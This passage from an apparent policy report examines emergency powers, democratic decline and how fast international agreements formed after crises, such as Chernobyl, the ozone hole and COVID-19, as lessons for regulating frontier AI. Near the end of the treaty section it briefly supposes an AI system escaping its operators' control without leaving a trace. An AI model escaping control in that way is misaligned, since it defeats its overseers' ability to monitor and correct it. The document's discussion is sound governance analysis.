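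Official death counts are also unreliable. The World Health Organization later estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have been expected without the pandemic, whereas governments had reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths. The largest gap was in India, a democracy, which disputed the estimate. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) argues that democracy and state capacity probably complement each other, both in preventing deaths and in reporting them honestly. A capable bureaucracy can count the dead accurately, but a government that faces no free press or competitive election has less reason to publish an embarrassing total. Comparisons based on official deaths may therefore make autocracies look more successful than they were.

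The evidence on speed suggests a modest delay in established democracies, probably of days or weeks. Whether the delay matters depends on how long a government has to act. An epidemic that doubles every three and a half days grows fourfold in a week, but a week would seldom decide the outcome if a government had six months. Neighbours' examples are less likely to help with frontier AI. Most of the governments that closed schools in March 2020 could point to others that had just done so, but very few countries host the companies that build the most capable models, and the first to restrict them would have no example to follow.

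### States of emergency and democratic decline

Many governments gave themselves emergency powers to fight COVID-19, and some observers feared they would keep them. On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament allowed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to rule by decree with no end date. The same law set prison terms of up to five years for some reporting about the virus. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, published that spring, rated 48 countries as at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic.

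Earlier research was part of the reason for concern. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than at other times. The first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59%, so the exact number depends on choices in the analysis.

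A 75% increase can still leave the risk low. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year (an invented figure), an emergency would raise it to 3.5%, and most emergencies would end without lasting harm. But Lührmann and Rooney report in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) that when a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy eventually collapsed 86% of the time.

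Their main example is Turkey. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. It also shut down 1,500 civil groups.

But Turkish democracy had been weakening for years before the coup attempt, and Erdoğan might have continued to dismantle it without a formal emergency. The same problem affects the whole comparison, because riots, coups and economic collapse damage democracy directly as well as leading governments to declare emergencies. A leader who already wants more power is also more likely to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for measurable factors such as economic development and inequality, but no dataset records a leader's intentions. An emergency can therefore be a symptom of democratic decline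 as well as making it worse.

The correlation is therefore good evidence that a state of emergency is a warning sign, but it does not show how much of the later decline would have happened anyway. It is an even weaker guide to what would happen if a well-functioning democracy declared an emergency over a real danger, because many of the cases involved democracies already in trouble.

### Does the design of emergency powers matter?

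Constitutions differ widely in how they provide for emergencies. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) scores them on six questions. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it and which dangers qualify. The other three concern whether the government can then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the media or seize property. The combined score runs from 0 (the tightest limits) to 1 (no limits).

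Democratic constitutions do not, on average, limit emergency powers more tightly than autocratic ones, since both groups average 0.31. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71, although Hungary was then a democracy in the European Union. If democracies abuse emergency powers less, it is probably because courts, newspapers and elections deter abuse.

The wording still seems to affect how often governments use these provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt had found in earlier research that governments declare emergencies more often when the constitution makes it easy. In *This time is different* (2021), they asked whether COVID-19 was an exception, since the danger was plainly real. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared an emergency over it. The two economists conclude that political incentives still largely explain which governments did so, and that many governments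 used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting. As a result, parliament did not vote to confirm the state of emergency, although the constitution required it to.

Other governments avoided declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued some fifty emergency decrees instead, and India's government ordered a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Britain's ministers made a similar but milder choice when they decided not to use the Civil Contingencies Act.

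Such choices complicate any study that counts declared emergencies. The Israel Democracy Institute says the many presidential orders issued in India under Narendra Modi amount to undeclared rule by decree, which such a count would miss. Governments also break the rules they have. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found that 115 of 853 declarations were unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules than democracies, and unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

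Bjørnskov and Voigt used natural disasters, which governments do not cause, to test whether emergency powers save lives, the usual argument for them. After accounting for how many people each disaster affected, they found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They suggest that governments used the powers for their own benefit.

That explanation goes further than the evidence. The pattern held whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which is odd if the use of emergency powers was causing the deaths. Countries with permissive constitutions may also have had weaker building codes or rescue services. The result gives reason to doubt that broad powers help in a disaster, but it doesn't establish that they cause deaths.

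V-Dem's researchers scored governments' pandemic responses on seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including discriminatory measures, restrictions on the media and emergency laws without a time limit. In *Worth the Sacrifice?* (2020), Seraphine Maerz and colleagues compared the scores with COVID-19 deaths and found that governments that violated these standards did not have lower death rates. Misreporting probably strengthens this conclusion, because a government that censors journalists may also hide deaths, which would make violations look more effective than they were.

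Maerz and colleagues found that governments gained no visible health benefit from the abuses, so a government can reasonably refuse to censor the press while still closing schools. The finding does not mean that lockdowns failed, because they did not count a lawful, temporary lockdown that applied equally to everyone as a violation.

### What war does to democracy

People who argue for rapid change cite war more often than any other emergency. Benmelech and Monteiro's *War and Democratic Backsliding* (2026) is the broadest study of how war affects democratic institutions. They began with 299 armed conflicts recorded since the late 1940s, each involving at least one government and causing at least 25 battle deaths a year. To separate the effect of one war from another, they dropped any country that fought in another conflict during the five years before the first began or the ten years after.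 That left 135 conflicts, about 78% of which were civil wars or other fighting between a government and rebels.

Their method is an event study, which lines up all the conflicts by their starting year and compares the countries that fought with countries that stayed at peace. In simplified form, the model is

log D = country's usual level + regional change that year + γ(τ) + error

where D is an average of five V-Dem democracy indices. The term γ(τ) applies only to countries in the conflict, τ years after it began. It measures how much their democracy scores have moved since the year before the war, relative to peaceful countries in the same region. Suppose a country's score falls by 5% while its peaceful neighbours' scores rise by 8%. The model would attribute the gap of roughly 13% to the war.

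Democracy scores fell by about 3% relative to the comparison countries in the year the conflict began. The gap kept growing for eight years, although the median conflict lasted only three. After ten years the gap was about 13%, with no sign of recovery.

Part of this gap arose because the average country's score rose by 16% over a decade while countries in conflict fell behind. War also made some countries less democratic, and its effects on particular freedoms were severe. Freedom of association was about 20% lower after ten years, and censorship and purges of judges increased. In the year a conflict began, the chance that a country would suspend its constitution rose by 16 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 5%.

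Benmelech and Monteiro found no sign that failing democracies are more likely to go to war, which could otherwise have explained the decline in democracy after war. A country's level of democracy did not predict whether it would be in conflict up to five years later, and the countries that did fight had been improving slightly faster than the others beforehand. A country that has recently liberalised quickly might slip back anyway, but the later decline stayed the same when Benmelech and Monteiro removed the countries with the steepest changes before the war.

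The study cannot rule out every hidden cause. The chance that a new leader would take power irregularly, for instance through a coup, rose by 10 percentage points in the year a conflict began. Yearly data make it hard to tell whether the fighting led to the coup, the coup started the fighting, or a deeper political crisis caused both.

The damage was also far from universal, and the table shows where it appeared. A dash means the gap is not stated as a single figure.

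| Where democracy declined | Gap after ten years | Where there was no clear decline |
|---|---|---|
| A first conflict for every country involved | About 30% | Later conflicts |
| Conflicts within a state | About 16% | Wars between states |
| Countries that won | Nearly 40% | Countries that lost |
| Countries that were democratic beforehand | – | Autocracies |
| Democracies with low state capacity | – | Countries with high state capacity |
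| Civil conflicts in ethnically divided societies | – | Civil conflicts in more homogeneous societies |

The six rows overlap, so they are not independent findings. A government that wins its country's first civil war in a poor, divided society could appear in every row of the left-hand column. Only about 30 of the conflicts were between states, which makes a modest decline in that group harder to detect. The estimate for winners also rests on a minority of the conflicts, since most ended without a clear victor.

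Benmelech and Monteiro then tested whether governments have to become more autocratic to win wars. In 274 cases where a country clearly won or lost, they examined whether changes in its democracy score during the war were associated with victory. Countries that became more autocratic were no more likely to win. Large changes in either direction were associated with defeat, which they attribute to political upheaval disrupting mobilisation.

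Causation may also run the other way, since a country that is losing a war may lose its government too, which would be recorded as a large change in its institutions. One result fits this explanation. In the fullest model, countries that became more democratic were significantly less likely to win, and it is hard to believe that freer elections caused their defeats. The study does not support the claim that autocracy helps countries win wars, but it can't show that autocracy makes them more likely to lose.

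The study also doesn't show that emergency powers are useless. V-Dem's indices don't directly measure a government's power to ration steel or convert a car factory. Britain and the United States took sweeping economic powers in the Second World War while their legislatures kept sitting, but the study starts too late to include either case. Its results are evidence against purging judges or silencing newspapers to win a war, but much weaker evidence against directing industry.

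This is somewhat reassuring for established democracies. They usually have high state capacity, and their wars since 1948 have mostly been abroad, so they match few of the conditions under which democracy declined. But the study provides relatively little evidence about the countries that fight most often, because it excluded overlapping conflicts. The United States, for example, appears only twice.

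An emergency over frontier AI would not clearly match either kind of war, because it might involve a foreign rival, but the government would also be using its powers against companies and researchers at home. If Benmelech and Monteiro are right that democracy suffers when leaders can use a crisis against domestic opponents, it matters most whom the government could use those powers against.

### Do emergency powers go away?

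Cross-country studies mostly measure whether democracy declines, not whether a particular emergency power lasts. A country can keep an emergency law for decades and still hold fair elections, and the United States is the clearest example.

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest declared during the banking crisis of 1933. Together they kept about 470 special legal powers available to the president. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, the powers that depended on those declarations ended two years later, and each new emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

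Presidents routinely renew national emergencies. The oldest still in force dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. At the end of 2025 about fifty were in effect, many more than the four that had alarmed the Senate.

The sunset clause does little because the president, who holds the emergency powers, can also renew them. Congress originally gave itself the right to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled that kind of vote invalid in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the measure, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. In practice, Congress usually needs the president's agreement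 to end an emergency early.

Most of the fifty emergencies let the government freeze the assets of particular foreigners or restrict trade with them, and they have little effect on most people in the United States. Congress could have passed permanent sanctions laws instead. But each declaration also lets the president invoke other emergency powers, so even a routine one creates some risk.

The economic historian Robert Higgs thinks this sort of persistence is normal. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that American government grew like a ratchet. The government takes new powers in a crisis and gives back only some of them afterwards, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Officials and businesses that benefit from a programme defend it, and the public gets used to a government that does more. Higgs was more concerned with governments' authority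 than with their spending.

Some examples fit his argument well. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country, although the United States was at peace. In 1943 Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do.

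Many other powers did lapse. The US government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920. It closed the War Production Board within months of victory in 1945 and removed most price controls the following year. Federal spending fell from over 40% of GDP during the war to about 11% in 1948, close to its level in 1940. More recently, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended after two years, as Parliament had planned. A section of the Patriot Act that US agencies had used to collect telephone records expired in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on renewing it.

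The ratchet thesis also lacks a good comparison case. Governments grew in almost every rich country during the twentieth century, as voters came to expect pensions, schools and health care. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments. Crises may have influenced the timing of American government's growth more than its eventual size.

Lists of emergency powers that survived or lapsed can't show how often such powers persist, because people choose the examples to make a point. The cases do suggest that whether a power lasts depends partly on who must act to renew it. The Coronavirus Act and Patriot Act powers ended because keeping them required a vote of the legislature, while a president can continue an American national emergency with a signature.

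Even when a legislature votes, it can be unclear whether an emergency has ended. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency, which parliament extended six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, two days after the president signed a law that made milder versions of several emergency powers part of ordinary law. Researchers could reasonably classify this emergency as having either ended or become permanent.

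## International agreements reached, or missed, under pressure

France's parliament could extend the country's state of emergency six times without any other country's agreement. To restrain a technology that other countries are also developing, a government needs those countries to accept limits too, and it cannot compel them with a domestic emergency law.

After negotiators adopt a treaty's text, governments sign it, but for most treaties a signature is not yet binding. Each state must still ratify the treaty, which means giving its final consent under its own constitution. In the United States, this usually requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those that have. In Tsebelis's terms, every state whose participation is essential is a veto player, and so are the domestic actors whose consent that state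 needs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 listed states must all ratify it first. The United States is one of them, and its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

After governments reach an agreement, they need a way to check that the others are keeping their promises, for as long as the danger lasts. States can also leave an agreement, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

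Some of the states needed for an agreement may not be democracies. A dictator can consent quickly because he has no parliament to persuade, but he can change his mind just as quickly. Outsiders also find it harder to tell whether he is complying when his country has no free press or opposition to expose him.

### How long the agreements took

The table counts time from the event that made each danger hard to ignore. The dates for the nuclear conventions come from official records, including the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and a list by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD-NEA, 2020).

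| Agreement | Shock | Talks began | Adopted | In force | Time since the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 14 June 1946 | Never | Never | Failed after almost 17 months |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 5 months to adoption, 6 to entry into force |
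| Convention on assistance after nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | 5 months, then 10 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | May 1992 | 17 June 1994 | 24 October 1996 | 8 years, then 10½ |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Report of the ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 2 years 4 months, then 3 years 7 months |
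| Security Council Resolution 1373 | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | Same day | 17 days |
| G20 financial programme | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 14 November 2008 | 2 April 2009 | No treaty | 6½ months |
| Amendments to the International Health Regulations | COVID-19 emergency, 30 January 2020 | November 2022 | 1 June 2024 | 19 September 2025 | 4 years 4 months, then 5 years 8 months |
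| WHO Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19 emergency, 30 January 2020 | February 2022 | 20 May 2025 | Not yet | 5 years 4 months to adoption |

The earlier hypothetical calculation of response times allowed 60 days for agreement with other states. Only Resolution 1373 was that quick. The fastest treaty took 153 days to adopt, which would have used most of the hypothetical government's 180-day lead time on this stage alone.

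Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting date. The Montreal Protocol, for example, took 13 years if counted from 1974, when chemists first warned about damage to the ozone layer.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

After Hiroshima the danger of atomic weapons was obvious, and the US government considered giving them up. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. By March a group of American advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had written a detailed plan. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a determined government from cheating, so they proposed that an international authority own the raw materials for atomic energy and run every activity that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would hold them all if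 the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American proposal. He chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and revised it. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival plan five days later.

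The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed first about who would give up what, and when. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to surrender them in stages as international control progressed. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining assets were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted both disclosed before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko wanted the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and consider controls afterwards. In Gosling's account, the Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce everyone else. The United States was bringing its troops home, and its officials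 saw the bomb as their main protection against the Soviet army in Europe.

Inspection was even harder to agree on, because any search thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them Soviet military secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. The Soviet position shifted a little. Cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies, but they would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

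Baruch also insisted on "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. The original plan had left out penalties because its drafters did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Critics at the time thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, which a Security Council veto would not prevent.

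At the end of December the commission voted for Baruch's proposals by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them, so they went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Better diplomacy would probably not have produced an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. American commitment was weak too. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that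 any one of several causes would have been enough. They warn that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is less well documented.

Only ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States officially proposed international ownership of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The plan failed because the Soviet Union, the other state whose agreement mattered most, wanted its own bomb. The episode counts against the idea that a frightening enough danger will produce agreement.

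### After Chernobyl: quick agreement on modest duties

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed the radiation before it made any announcement. On 21 May, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body to which both superpowers belonged, decided to have two treaties drafted, one requiring states to report such accidents and another to help them assist one another.

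Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed both texts by consensus on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had issued on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, after the American accident at Three Mile Island.

The two treaties imposed light duties. Under the first, a state whose accident could send significant radiation across a border had to tell the countries at risk immediately, give the time, place and nature of the accident, and supply data to help them protect people. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons was voluntary. States could also opt out of binding settlement of disputes. Under the second treaty, a country asked for help could decide whether to give any. Neither treaty required a government to change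 how it built or ran a reactor.

The rules for entry into force also helped, because each convention took effect thirty days after only three states had consented to it. The notification convention was therefore in force by late October, but it did not yet bind the United States, one of the countries that mattered most, which ratified it only in 1988.

Rules on how safely states run their reactors took far longer. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that it contained no provisions for verification. States report on their own performance, and other members review the reports. Chatham House holds that Chernobyl forced through binding agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked. That is true of the duty to report accidents, but the Soviet Union no longer existed by the time the reactor safety treaty was ready.

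### The Montreal Protocol: a weak treaty that grew

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but the European Community resisted stricter international limits.

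In March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty. It committed them to research and cooperation and created a procedure for adding limits on CFCs later, but set none itself. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Talks on a protocol with limits began in December 1986 and finished in nine months.

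The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to freeze their CFC consumption and then halve it by the end of the century, and it gave developing countries ten extra years. But the parties could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a qualified majority, and the new limits would bind every member without another round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the industrial countries moved their own deadline up to 1996. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

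The CFC industry was unusually easy to deal with. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol faced limits on trade in the chemicals, which gave them a reason to join. From 1990 a fund paid for developing countries to switch, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards.

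Compliance was also easy to check. Governments reported what they produced and traded, and scientists could measure CFCs in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 scientists used such measurements to show that somebody was still releasing a banned CFC, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

The Montreal Protocol is the best example in this section of states accepting strict limits on an industry. But ozone loss was gradual, so the parties could start with a limit that was too weak and correct it as the science improved. That approach would be risky for a threat that becomes irreversible early. Companies making refrigerators also lost little by using a different gas, whereas a company told to stop developing its most capable AI system has no equivalent product to sell instead.

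### Resolution 1373: binding rules in 17 days

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member state without waiting for any of them to ratify. A resolution needs nine votes from the council's fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China.

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted about five minutes. The resolution ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of people involved in terrorism, deny them refuge and report on progress within 90 days. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had only four by the time of the attacks. The Council in effect imposed much of that treaty on 189 states.

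China and Russia had their own reasons to agree, because both described separatists at home as terrorists. The resolution required little of the permanent members that they did not already want to do.

Legal scholars objected that the Council's fifteen members had legislated for the whole world, when the Council had usually dealt with particular conflicts and countries. The resolution mentioned human rights only in connection with refugees. It did not define terrorism, so each government could choose its own definition, and human rights groups accused several governments of using the new duty to justify laws against their opponents. European judges objected to some of the results, and in 2006 an EU court annulled a decision to freeze the funds of an Iranian opposition group because the EU had given the group neither reasons nor a hearing.

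The resolution also has no end date, and any permanent member can veto its repeal, as the president could in the earlier worked example.

Every member state eventually complied with the requirement to file a first report, but a report is much easier to produce than a working system for tracing money. Although the Council had acted quickly, some governments lacked the trained staff to do what it had ordered.

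The same procedure would not work against a permanent member. The Security Council could tell almost any other country to stop training a dangerous model, but the United States and China could each veto a restriction on themselves.

### The financial crisis, 2008 and 2009

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, the most urgent cooperation was between central banks and took place without a treaty. On 8 October the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland cut interest rates together. The US Federal Reserve also lent dollars to other central banks, which lent them to commercial banks at home that could no longer borrow dollars elsewhere. Each central bank already had the legal authority to do its part, and their officials already knew one another.

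The G20, a group of large economies, began in 1999 as a forum for finance ministers. Its national leaders first met in November 2008, during the global financial crisis. In London the following April, they agreed to triple the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to $750 billion and replaced an existing committee of regulators with a stronger body, the Financial Stability Board.

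Chatham House attributes this speed partly to all the major economies facing the same failures at once and understanding how those failures were spreading. A small group can also decide quickly because it leaves most people out, and Chatham House points out that poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence over the rules that followed.

Governments were slower to keep promises that required later action at home, and sometimes broke them. In November 2008 G20 leaders pledged to avoid new trade barriers for a year. The World Bank found that 17 of the G20's members had introduced measures that restricted trade by the following March. In 2010 IMF members agreed to give emerging economies more votes, but the reform could not take effect without the United States, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015. Countries also agreed on international bank rules in 2010, with years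 to phase them in, and were still putting the last parts into effect in the mid-2020s.

Governments acted faster when they could use existing powers than when they needed new consent. The US Congress held up an IMF reform for five years, though its members would have given up little by approving it.

### The Pandemic Agreement, 2020 to 2026

COVID-19 killed millions of people worldwide, yet talks on a treaty to handle the next pandemic better did not begin until two years into the emergency. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate one and aimed to finish by May 2024, but missed that date. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that a committee approved the text on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it the next day. The United States had announced in January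 that it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the final talks.

Negotiators left the hardest question to an annex, so the agreement was still incomplete when it was adopted. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly to develop tests and vaccines. Countries that supply them want a guaranteed share of what companies make from them. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses while many poorer ones waited. Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said that none of them wanted to depend on "charity" next time (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

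African states propose that countries keep control of their pathogen samples and data and give access only to users who accept binding terms. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible access. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that both models include legally binding contracts, but the two sides disagree about when a user's obligations should begin. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed draft contracts that would create obligations from the outset. The EU and other industrial countries replied that imposing full obligations on early research could slow it and push companies to get data elsewhere.

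The annex to the WHO pandemic agreement was due in May 2026, but that month the assembly gave negotiators until May 2027. They had still not agreed after nine rounds of talks since July 2025, although the Brazilian co-chair said after the November talks that they had made considerable progress, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds were planned for January, February and March 2027.

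As of early December 2026, more than six and a half years after the WHO declared the emergency, the agreement binds no country. Countries cannot sign it until the assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account published by the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that a few delegations negotiating pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) saw no reason to rush because the stakes were so high. Their caution is reasonable, since a country that gives up its bargaining power for a vague promise may regret it in the next pandemic, but that pandemic could also arrive before the negotiations finish.

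The WHO's members changed an older treaty more quickly. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which already required states to report dangerous outbreaks, and created a new, higher level of international alarm. Under the regulations, an amendment binds every member that does not reject it within a set period, so the changes did not have to wait for 60 countries to ratify them. They took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them.

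### What the faster agreements had in common

The quick agreements needed the consent of only a few parties. Each Chernobyl convention came into force after three ratifications, and the joint rate cut needed only six central banks. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, from countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Pandemic Agreement needs nearly all the WHO's members to broadly agree, and then 60 ratifications.

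They also went through existing institutions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the United Nations existed in 1946 and the WHO in 2020. The difference seems to be whether the institution already has the authority to act, as the Security Council and the central banks did, or only provides a place to negotiate.

Compliance was easy to verify in the cases where states accepted new duties towards one another. Radiation and CFCs drift across borders, where other countries can measure them. In 1946, by contrast, the Americans could not have checked Soviet compliance without sending people into Soviet factories.

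Limited obligations are the hardest condition to apply, because Resolution 1373 imposed sweeping ones. But their burden fell mostly on states that had no vote. It seems an agreement's obligations need not be light for everyone, as long as the parties who can block it find them tolerable.

Chatham House adds that, to produce agreement, a crisis should hurt all the major powers equally. The 2008 financial crisis fits that condition, but Chernobyl did most of its damage in the Soviet Union, and the September 2001 attacks struck one country. COVID-19 hurt everyone and led to the slowest bargaining in the table. Shared harm may help, but these cases give little reason to think it is necessary or sufficient.

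Nine agreements are too few to prove any of this, and common features are easy to find once one knows which cases succeeded. The aftermath of Fukushima is a useful check. By 2011 the Convention on Nuclear Safety had been in force for 15 years, and its members met regularly to review one another's reports. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would require new reactors to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site and would use the same aim to guide improvements to old ones. It called for no new inspectors. Yet the amendment failed, and in 2015 the members adopted a political declaration instead, as Liou recounts in *International Legal Instruments Corroborate Liability, Safety Regimes*.

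The United States and other countries with many older reactors opposed the amendment, partly because upgrading them could have been expensive. This fits the theory only if the obligation was not "limited", and that condition predicts nothing if "limited" just means whatever states turn out to accept. The condition is useful only if someone estimates the cost to each necessary state before the talks begin. On that reading, Fukushima shows that an existing treaty and an easy reporting system are not enough to secure agreement when one demand is expensive for a powerful member.

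Rivals can agree to intrusive inspection. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile plants. Stalin's government would hardly have accepted such inspections in 1946. But the talks had begun in 1981 and succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and changed Soviet policy, and nobody can count on a change of leader coming in time.

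An agreement to halt frontier AI would have the advantage that very few countries host the leading developers. Otherwise, it looks more like the failed 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy than the conventions agreed after Chernobyl in 1986. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models and training methods. A duty to report serious AI accidents would be much closer to the Chernobyl conventions, and states might plausibly agree on one within months of a shock. But the 1986 duty was credible partly because a government that hid a reactor accident could expect its neighbours to detect the radiation, whereas an AI system that escaped its operators' control might leave no trace that another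 country could recognise.

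## Surveys, crisis exercises and scenario studies

No government has yet had to deal with an AI system that escaped its operators and left no trace. Researchers can still survey the public about what it would accept in an emergency, run crisis exercises with officials, and use scenarios to work out what a government would need.

### Giving up liberties during COVID-19

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) uses about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly online survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries, run from the end of March 2020 to January 2021. In March and April 2020, 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea, answered a longer survey.

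Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 10, and Alsan and colleagues counted anyone who answered above 5 as willing. In the first weeks, about 61% of Americans were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms to protect everyone's health during "a crisis like the current one". More than 80% of Chinese respondents were willing, but only 42% of Japanese respondents were.

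Fewer people agreed when the statement named a particular liberty. The table gives averages for the whole weekly survey.

| What people were willing to do in a crisis | Share willing |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice their own rights and freedoms | 75% |
| Let the government control the media | 61% |
| Suspend democratic procedures and give the leader more power | 57% |
| Let the government access their personal data | 57% |

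The longer survey also asked how many of every 100 people who would otherwise die of COVID-19 a policy would have to save before the respondent would support it. The average answer was 49 for tracking infected people's phones and 55 for tracking everyone's.

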